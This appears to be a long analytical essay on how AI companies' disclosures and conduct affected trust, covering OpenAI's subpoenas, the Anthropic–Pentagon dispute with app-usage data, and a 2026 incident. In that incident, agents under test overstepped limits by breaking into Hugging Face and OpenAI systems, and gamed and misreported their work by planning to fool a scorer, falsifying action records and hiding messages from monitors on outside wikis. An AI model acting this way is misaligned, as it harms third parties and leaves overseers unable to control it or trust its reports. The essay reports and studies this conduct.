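In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees. Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure and had filed a court brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against the company. It had also worked on SB 53, a California bill that required frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

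The San Francisco Standard reported the subpoena in September. Calvin waited until the governor had signed the bill to describe the demands in full, because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from it. On October 10, he accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

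OpenAI defended the subpoenas by saying it had a right to know who was behind its opponents. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups kept dodging questions about who funded them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that Encode had inserted itself into a lawsuit and could expect routine questions. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only offered comments to harmonise the bill with other standards. He also published the list of documents OpenAI had requested.

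Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduced the list and Kwon's replies. Several of the nine requests concerned Musk and fit OpenAI's explanation. But one asked for all documents about the governance of OpenAI, another for the identity of every Encode funder, and a third for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Kwon answered that "all" was standard language that lawyers on each side negotiate down. That is plausible for a dispute between large companies, but a nonprofit with three employees still has to pay someone to negotiate. Its private messages about a bill also have little to do with whether Musk was funding it.

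Encode said it had no funding from Musk and refused to hand anything over. By Calvin's account, OpenAI never replied. That could mean OpenAI had wanted only the answer about Musk, or that the demand had already served its purpose. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, received a similar demand and said he would have happily answered a question about Musk's money with "man I wish". At least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Separately, in August, a magistrate judge had blocked OpenAI for the time being from inquiring further into Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company and Meta's possible role in it, according to Koenig (2025), *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. The judge did not find that OpenAI had tried to intimidate anyone.

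Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the affair "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk, Goldman reported. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but warned it against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam was not a habitual critic of OpenAI. In 2024 he had argued against giving employees a broad right to disclose company secrets. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody working there had known about the subpoenas. If so, most staff learned of them from Calvin when the public did.

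Kwon said that OpenAI's employees were free to disagree with the company about regulation, and Achiam kept his job after the post. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded his team of seven and gave him the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By August he had left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Nobody has shown that the post was connected to either change. The subpoenas had a longer effect outside the company, and in 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed them among the things that unsettled nonprofit leaders about OpenAI.

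### Admissions and leaks compared

| Case | Product failure | Conduct revelation | Who disclosed the conduct | Measurable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April | Flattered users and encouraged bad impulses | Good test results outweighed testers' doubts | OpenAI | Withdrawal began within four days of the full release |
| Grok, July | Antisemitic posts | A looser instruction, and no safety report for Grok 4 by late August | xAI's published instructions, then the press | Apology within four days |
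| Meta, August | Sexual conversations with minors | Written rules allowed romantic talk with children | Reuters, from an internal document | Rules changed, letter from a senator |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | None at issue | Promised report came late | Anyone could see it was missing, and the press pressed Google | Letter from 60 parliamentarians |
| Subpoenas, August to October | None | Broad demands for critics' documents | The recipients | At least seven groups came forward, and a senior employee objected |

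OpenAI's admission about GPT-4o drew a milder reaction than Meta's leaked rules. Developers and bloggers said that OpenAI had made a bad decision, while a senator said that Meta did not care about children. OpenAI's candour may not explain the difference, because permitting romantic talk with children is far worse than ignoring a vague unease about a chatbot's tone and would have caused more outrage however it became known. OpenAI also reversed its decision within days, whereas Meta's rules might have stood for years if Reuters had not asked about them.

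OpenAI's admission was only partly voluntary, too. Millions of users could see that GPT-4o flattered people, so even an evasive company would have admitted it, and that part of the statement is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI is candid. The disclosure of the testers' doubts is better evidence, since OpenAI could have left them out and probably nobody would have known. OpenAI deserves some credit for including them, but less than a company would earn by reporting a serious fault that no user had noticed.

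The choice of cases also distorts the answer. All of them can be studied because they attracted attention. A company that admits a fault and hears no more about it does not appear in a comparison like this one, so the cases probably overstate how much harm an admission does. Comparing admissions with leaks also leaves out successful concealment, the outcome that harms the company least.

The cases provide a little more evidence about which audience reacts to what. Users noticed the flattery and the Hitler posts. Politicians objected to Meta's written rules and Google's late report, and an OpenAI employee risked his career over subpoenas that had no effect on any product. This fits the prediction that conduct matters more to employees and policymakers, but five episodes and one employee are too few to establish it. The cases provide very little evidence about the public's trust, because an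 annual survey of trust in these brands would combine the effects of several episodes.

Even the letters are an unreliable measure. OpenAI released a research tool called Deep Research in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first Gemini card. No group of parliamentarians wrote to OpenAI about it. Gemini was free to everyone, which may have made its delay seem worse. But Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, gave TIME a simpler reason for choosing Google, which was that DeepMind has its headquarters nearby in London.

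## February and March 2026: the Pentagon contract and the ChatGPT boycott

At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the US military, and about a day later OpenAI announced its own contract with the military. Neither decision changed what Claude or ChatGPT did for ordinary users. App data from the next few days therefore isolate consumers' reactions to company conduct better than any evidence from 2025.

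### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat those limits as a security risk at the time, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

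In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to agree. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

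Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

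According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the military had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If so, the two sides mainly disagreed about who would define those terms and enforce the limits. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the department's latest wording included "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Hegseth's side argued that no supplier should be able to veto military operations. One of his officials said Anthropic had expected the department to call the company in real time whenever the military needed an exception.

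At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Amodei said the government had never before applied the designation to an American company.

### OpenAI's deal and its amendments

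OpenAI announced its agreement late that evening. Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits. Critics therefore accused him of undercutting a rival he had just endorsed.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, defended the contract as having "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments". OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software, and its staff would stay involved. The company argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, and that the contract did not allow this. It also said it opposed Anthropic's designation and had asked the department to offer every AI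 company the same terms.

The contract nevertheless allowed "all lawful purposes", which was essentially what Anthropic had refused. It prohibited the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI pointed out that the contract referred to the rules as they stood, so the government could not loosen it by changing them later. This did not address Amodei's complaint that existing law permitted too much surveillance.

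On Monday, March 2, Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) quoted the same admission. He apologised for the deal's haste and appearance but maintained that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute.

The amendments went further than his apology by prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data, Amodei's main example. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the amendments a significant improvement on surveillance, but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons. The word "intentionally" also leaves it unclear whether the ban covers data that the military collects by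 accident. Outside analysts and some OpenAI staff wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract because OpenAI had published only parts of it.

### The designation in the courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March while the case continued. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the second.

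On August 27 Lin struck down the first designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the second, two to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions about regulation. The dissenting judge wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The wording of the two laws may partly explain why the two rulings differed, since the first law concerns sabotage by "an adversary" and the second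 sabotage by "any person".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). On November 20, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of December 2026, the second designation still appears to be in force, although Lin has ruled the first unlawful.

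Lin wrote that "trust" was the only argument specific to Anthropic left in the government's case before her. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable model, but said it could not trust a company that had criticised it so openly. Lin did not take this claim at face value, though if true it would show a policymaker losing trust in a company over its conduct while admiring its product. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, a Pentagon official had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity. The appeals court's majority took the department's doubts about reliability seriously, so the two rulings leave it unclear how much trust officials had lost.

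### What the app figures measure

A "delete ChatGPT" campaign spread on X and Reddit, and one post demanded "proof of cancellation", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'*. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. The table shows the American figures as changes from the day before. A dash means Lee gave no figure.

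| | Friday, Feb 27 | Saturday, Feb 28 | Sunday, March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

For every 100 people who removed ChatGPT on Friday, 395 did so on Saturday, a rise of 295%. We can't tell from this what share of users left. From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days, so Americans deleted the app about as often in four days as they normally would in twelve. Some may have kept their accounts and continued to use the website.

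The jump in one-star reviews started from a tiny base. ChatGPT received just over 5,000 of them on Monday, 480% more than on Sunday. The daily percentage changes imply roughly 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday, if all the figures describe the same set of reviews. On that basis, Saturday's 775% rise was fewer than 400 extra reviews, for a product with more than 900 million users.

Daily use is a better guide to how many people left. The weekend falls in the table look large, but many people use ChatGPT for work or study and probably use it less on Saturdays and Sundays anyway. Compared with the previous week, its daily American users were down only 2%. (Lee's comparison date, February 23, was a Monday, so even that figure may include some of the weekend dip.)

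ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. If that ratio also held for daily users in the United States, 2% of ChatGPT's users would have been more than Claude's entire audience, and Claude's growth of about 27% over the three days would have equaled less than half of 1% of ChatGPT's users. Most of the people missing from ChatGPT had therefore not moved to Claude, at least not on their phones. On Monday, ChatGPT's daily users worldwide rose by 3% and Claude's by 10%, so at 60 to 1 ChatGPT added about 18 times as many people.

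Claude did much better at attracting new users. Its US downloads doubled between Thursday and Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On Monday, its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. This comparison favours Claude, the smaller app, because most people who wanted ChatGPT already had it.

Lee's figures end on March 3, when uninstalls were still rising, so they cannot show whether the shift lasted. In 2018, many Facebook users said they had deleted the app, but overall use held steady, so the early uninstalls may not mean a lasting loss for ChatGPT. Establishing one would require months of data on reinstalls and cancelled subscriptions.

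### Values, politics and publicity

The timing suggests that many people were reacting to the companies' decisions. Claude's downloads jumped on Friday, before OpenAI announced its deal late that day, so the initial increase was probably a response to Anthropic's refusal or to Trump's attack on it. ChatGPT's downloads rose on Friday and fell on Saturday, after the announcement. The uninstalls are the best evidence of disapproval, because someone who was just curious about Claude could have kept both apps.

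It is less clear what they disapproved of. One campaign post told ChatGPT users that they were "now training a war machine", but Anthropic had put its models on the government's classified networks before any other frontier developer. Switching to Claude makes more sense for someone who objected to domestic surveillance, or who disliked OpenAI taking the contract hours after the government had punished Anthropic.

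Partisan feeling is the hardest explanation to rule out. Trump had described Anthropic as a left-wing enemy, and downloading Claude was a free and easy way for his opponents to protest. They could do so without having any view on whether Anthropic tests its models carefully. Sensor Tower's estimates do not divide users by party, so they cannot separate this motive from concern about the contract.

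Publicity explains part of the rise in Claude's downloads. Google's Gemini had no part in the dispute, but its American downloads rose by 9%, compared with a usual daily average of 2%. Some of that increase may have come from people leaving ChatGPT. Claude, unlike Gemini, was in the headlines, so publicity alone could have given it a larger boost. Publicity would not explain why so many people deleted ChatGPT.

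Claude was already rising in Apple's App Store before the confrontation, from 124th on January 28 to the twenties by February 22. Advertising, product improvements or earlier news of the dispute could explain that climb, though the last twenty places are usually the hardest to gain. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by letting users import their saved memory. But neither advertising nor a new feature is a good explanation for a jump in ChatGPT uninstalls the day after OpenAI announced its deal.

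### A public contract and a leaked secret

This is the clearest case of consumers reacting to conduct, because ChatGPT itself did not change between Friday and Saturday, and the contract covered classified military systems that ordinary customers would never use. With Meta's chatbot rules, by contrast, readers could be angry about both a faulty product and a damaging document. ChatGPT was also much easier to leave than Facebook had been in 2018, but only a small share of its users seem to have stopped using it in the first few days.

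OpenAI's contract also differed from the exit agreements because the company announced it and published the main clauses within a day. Someone who deleted ChatGPT over the deal had learned something about OpenAI's priorities, but had little new reason to doubt the test results in its system cards, because the company had not hidden the deal. The main exception was that Altman had earlier supported Anthropic's limits, which made it reasonable to ask how far to trust his public assurances.

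Openness also made the problem easier to fix. Critics could point out that protection for commercially bought data was missing, and OpenAI added it within three days. By contrast, when Meta deleted its rules about romantic chats with children, outsiders still could not see what else the document allowed.

On March 4, The Information published a leaked internal Anthropic memo in which Amodei called much of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's messaging "just straight up lies". By then Claude had spent four days at the top of Apple's App Store, so the memo cannot have caused the surge.

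## July to December 2026: OpenAI's rogue agents, late disclosures and fired researchers

The ChatGPT boycott followed a contract, not a change in ChatGPT. In July 2026 OpenAI had a far worse problem with the technology itself, when models it was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI admitted responsibility one day after linking the break-in to its models. But from September outsiders kept finding related activity it had not disclosed, and around the start of October it fired three safety researchers.

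### What the agents did

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and using software tools. In July OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company left out many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

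OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. By July 8, some of them were leaving messages for one another in an internal system that distributes software, and agents also used flaws in it to get online. Over the next few days, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents then targeted OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data.

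No person had directed the break-in. Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible to solve as intended, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that an earlier training run had reinforced some complicated forms of cheating. In the 1995 trust model, the break-in is mainly a failure of ability, because OpenAI could not contain its agents.

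The behaviour began before the test. An agent left the first message in the internal system on May 12, during training, and an agent first reached the internet without permission on May 26. Much of the later argument was about who had noticed the behaviour.

### What OpenAI knew and said by the end of August

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its network. It found on July 20 that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

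One day is fast, but OpenAI had little to gain from waiting. Hugging Face had already gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If investigators had traced the attack to OpenAI first, the company would have looked much worse. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent".

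OpenAI's first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) also said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of its own network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the wording could easily have made OpenAI seem quicker than it was. On July 28, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services during the incident, and for a few more during other tests. It said it had found no other activity of similar severity or scale.

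OpenAI's own report of August 26 was more damaging and more candid. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and had also seen some forbidden internet access. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the software system. Security staff closed one route and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

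OpenAI also admitted that it already had software for monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, but had not used it on these tests. The software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold.

As with the GPT-4o testers' doubts, outsiders could not have known what OpenAI's team saw in May, so OpenAI deserves more credit for disclosing it than for claiming responsibility in July. Forlini noted that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

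### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. They spent six days at its offices, in three visits of about two days each that began on July 29, August 5 and August 15. OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It invited them back after they raised questions about the data, and their set of agent transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300.

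METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of those agents were copies of an unreleased research model. About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

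OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after the test's solutions, but METR gave a different account of their purpose. According to METR, the agents worked out how to produce the required answers within hours. Their written reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to fool. Some agents also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts.

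The correction shows the value of an outside check. The July explanation suggested that the models were just looking for the test's answers, but METR's account describes planned deception of the people running the test, which anyone relying on the results of such tests needs to know about.

METR's review had considerable limits. OpenAI restricted it to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the message boards of May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. The review also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the arrangement. METR wrote that the removals did not affect its conclusions except where it said otherwise. The Decoder reported that METR thought a full investigation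 of such an incident could take weeks or months.

Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that these agents had lied to it, but said it might not have noticed if they had.

METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It praised the staff it dealt with as forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. It also acknowledged a conflict of interest, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR wrote that this had influenced some of its decisions about wording and redaction, but not its main conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, raised the same concern, telling Fortune that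 METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion".

### The wiki that OpenAI had not mentioned

On September 4, Reuters published the first of several stories about things OpenAI had not disclosed. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, drew on a report by independent researchers and on people familiar with the matter. Starting in May, OpenAI agents had used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers, as another message board. They posted tips for cheating on tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding their behaviour. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, agents created backups.

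The researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale Collective, counted more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported about 17,000 posts on a site that had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years.

OpenAI already knew about the wiki, which was more serious for trust. Two people told Reuters that officials had learned of it "weeks ago" and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Reuters and Fortune later reported that the company had known for months. OpenAI has not said when it found out. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) wrote that, according to the researchers' report, the agents' posts stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses came to the site. The posts began in May and lasted roughly two months, so if OpenAI discovered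 them at the time of those visits, it had probably known since about July.

Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. It argued that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that incident. It also complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to let it see the findings before publication. That is a reasonable excuse for a vague first reply, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's earlier silence.

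On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" and said such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company described the episode as similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed. It said the industry had no standard for reporting such cases and promised to publish its own framework within weeks.

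This defence has some merit. OpenAI staff had described the internal message boards in a talk on August 5, and a footnote in METR's report mentioned that OpenAI's researchers had seen models improvise several kinds of unauthorised message board since at least May. A very careful reader could have guessed that more existed. But the footnote did not help the owner of a German wiki. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, told Reuters that OpenAI had still not contacted him by September 9, even though the site's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

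The lack of a standard also can't explain why OpenAI gave different answers to different officials, if that is what happened. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had asked the company after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived before September 4, OpenAI told a regulator that could demand the information while withholding it from two members of Congress who had asked.

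### More sites, and more than 100 organisations

Within days, other investigators found more sites that the agents had used. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed six sets of findings, each identifying more than ten additional sites. These included old wikis, text-storage sites and a chemistry site that a Massachusetts schoolteacher set up in 2008. Reuters thought the behaviour fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

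Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 undisclosed sites, and the Nightingale researchers counted 23. If the two searches were independent, the total number of sites, including those nobody has found, would be roughly the product of the two counts divided by the number of sites on both lists. With 12 sites in common, the estimate would be 18 × 23 / 12, or about 35. With only 6 in common, it would be 69. Reuters reported that most investigators found the same core set but didn't say how many sites any two lists shared. The investigators were also following some of the same clues, so the estimate would probably be too low.

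On September 16, International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) summarised another Reuters report. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, had found that agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as May 13. Researchers who reviewed the activity thought the agents were trying to map or test the network, but found no evidence that this had led to a breach. OpenAI's August report had mentioned that an agent used one person's Hugging Face credential in May to open a file about biology, but not the suspected network testing. Either OpenAI had not found that activity or it had decided to leave it out.

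At the start of October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents (Geo News' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* (2026)). The figure covered notices sent by September 26. Four went to Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expected the work to take months. It admitted that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied" (IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026)).

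The announcement made OpenAI look worse because in July the company had described the other cases as "a small number". It was, however, the sort of disclosure OpenAI's critics had been asking for. A notice does not prove that a break-in occurred, and OpenAI said that Hugging Face was still the most severe case it had found.

| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned, and from whom |
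|---|---|---|---|
| Internal message board | From May 12 | A team saw signs in late May | August 5, from OpenAI |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 10 to 13 | July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face; OpenAI named its models on July 21 |
| Posts on the German wiki | From May, for about two months | Weeks or months before September | September 4, from independent researchers and Reuters |
| Testing of Hugging Face's servers | From May 13 | Not known | Mid-September, from an independent researcher |
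| Activity affecting more than 100 organisations | Various dates | During its review | Start of October, from OpenAI |

### The employees who had warned executives

In August OpenAI had blamed its slow response on a failure to pass information upwards. But on September 29, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had e-mailed senior executives months before the break-in to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

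The warning described a gap similar to the one OpenAI admitted in August, when it said its monitoring software had not covered the ExploitGym tests. The similarity doesn't prove that heeding the warning would have prevented the attack. The e-mails were about monitoring in general, and the research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. Executives at a company this size also receive many warnings, most of them about problems that never occur.

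Still, the report makes the break-in look more like a result of OpenAI's priorities than a failure of ability. Jan Leike had criticised those priorities when he resigned in 2024. The company's new alarms and shutdown rules would help counter them only if executives could not overrule those safeguards.

### Three dismissals

In the same week as the notice about 100 organisations, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry.

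OpenAI accused the three of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Press reports said that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, some of it reportedly about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to the Chinese report *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (爱范儿, 2026), OpenAI added that an investigation had confirmed the violations and that the three had damaged the trust its work depends on.

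The following week, the three replied in a letter to the committees that oversee safety at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a separate explanation for each of them.

| Researcher | Work that brought contact with outsiders or sensitive material | Explanation in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Dealing with METR during its investigation | OpenAI was still developing its policies, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood |
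| Balesni | Seeking commitments across companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring | He worked with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Using an executive's e-mail account for recruiting, with permission | She asked the IT department to end her access and it failed to; she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

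They also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their own work. They had heard rumours that they shared a memo meant for the board. They called this accusation mistaken, and nobody at OpenAI had put it to them.

The letter contradicts only part of the company's charge. Balesni evidently did share material with outsiders, and Korbak's job required him to talk to METR. They dispute whether this broke the rules. Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI's working habits were looser than its written policies and it then began to enforce those policies. That would still be a poor way to treat people who had followed the habits in good faith. The three wrote that employees were now "guessing where the line is".

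The fired employees did not accuse OpenAI of retaliation in the letter. By October 9, they were saying that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputed (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

Outsiders can't settle this from the published statements. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared or which organisation received it. It also isn't clear whether the information concerned the undisclosed incidents. If it did not, comparing the three researchers to people who expose a cover-up would be wrong. Joshua Achiam, who had opposed part of the "Right to Warn" letter, wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the type of information was crucial to judging whether dismissal was justified.

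Casar said that it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", but the three were probably not whistleblowers in the legal sense. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explained that California law protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government, the police or their own company, but not those who go to the press or a private organisation. He knew of no other law that would protect them. He thought this exclusion was probably right, but withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had treated the three fairly.

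This legal limit helps companies keep secrets, but private groups were doing much of the outside checking. OpenAI had brought METR into its offices and shown it confidential transcripts, and in September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access. Under the law as Bullock describes it, whether an employee may talk to such a group depends largely on the company's permission, so careful employees will say less if the company is unclear about what it permits.

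### David Robinson's resignation

On October 3, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), the safety reports for 12 of its launches. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough".

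Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduced TechCrunch's quotations from Robinson. He criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" that grow larger as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. At OpenAI, he had never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety. He considered staying to fight for change, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to think about it.

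OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was strengthening its security and monitoring and expanding its work with outside evaluators. He added, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had publicly paused some training in August, but in early September it had also introduced Astra, a model whose written reasoning reveals less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, according to OpenAI's own tests.

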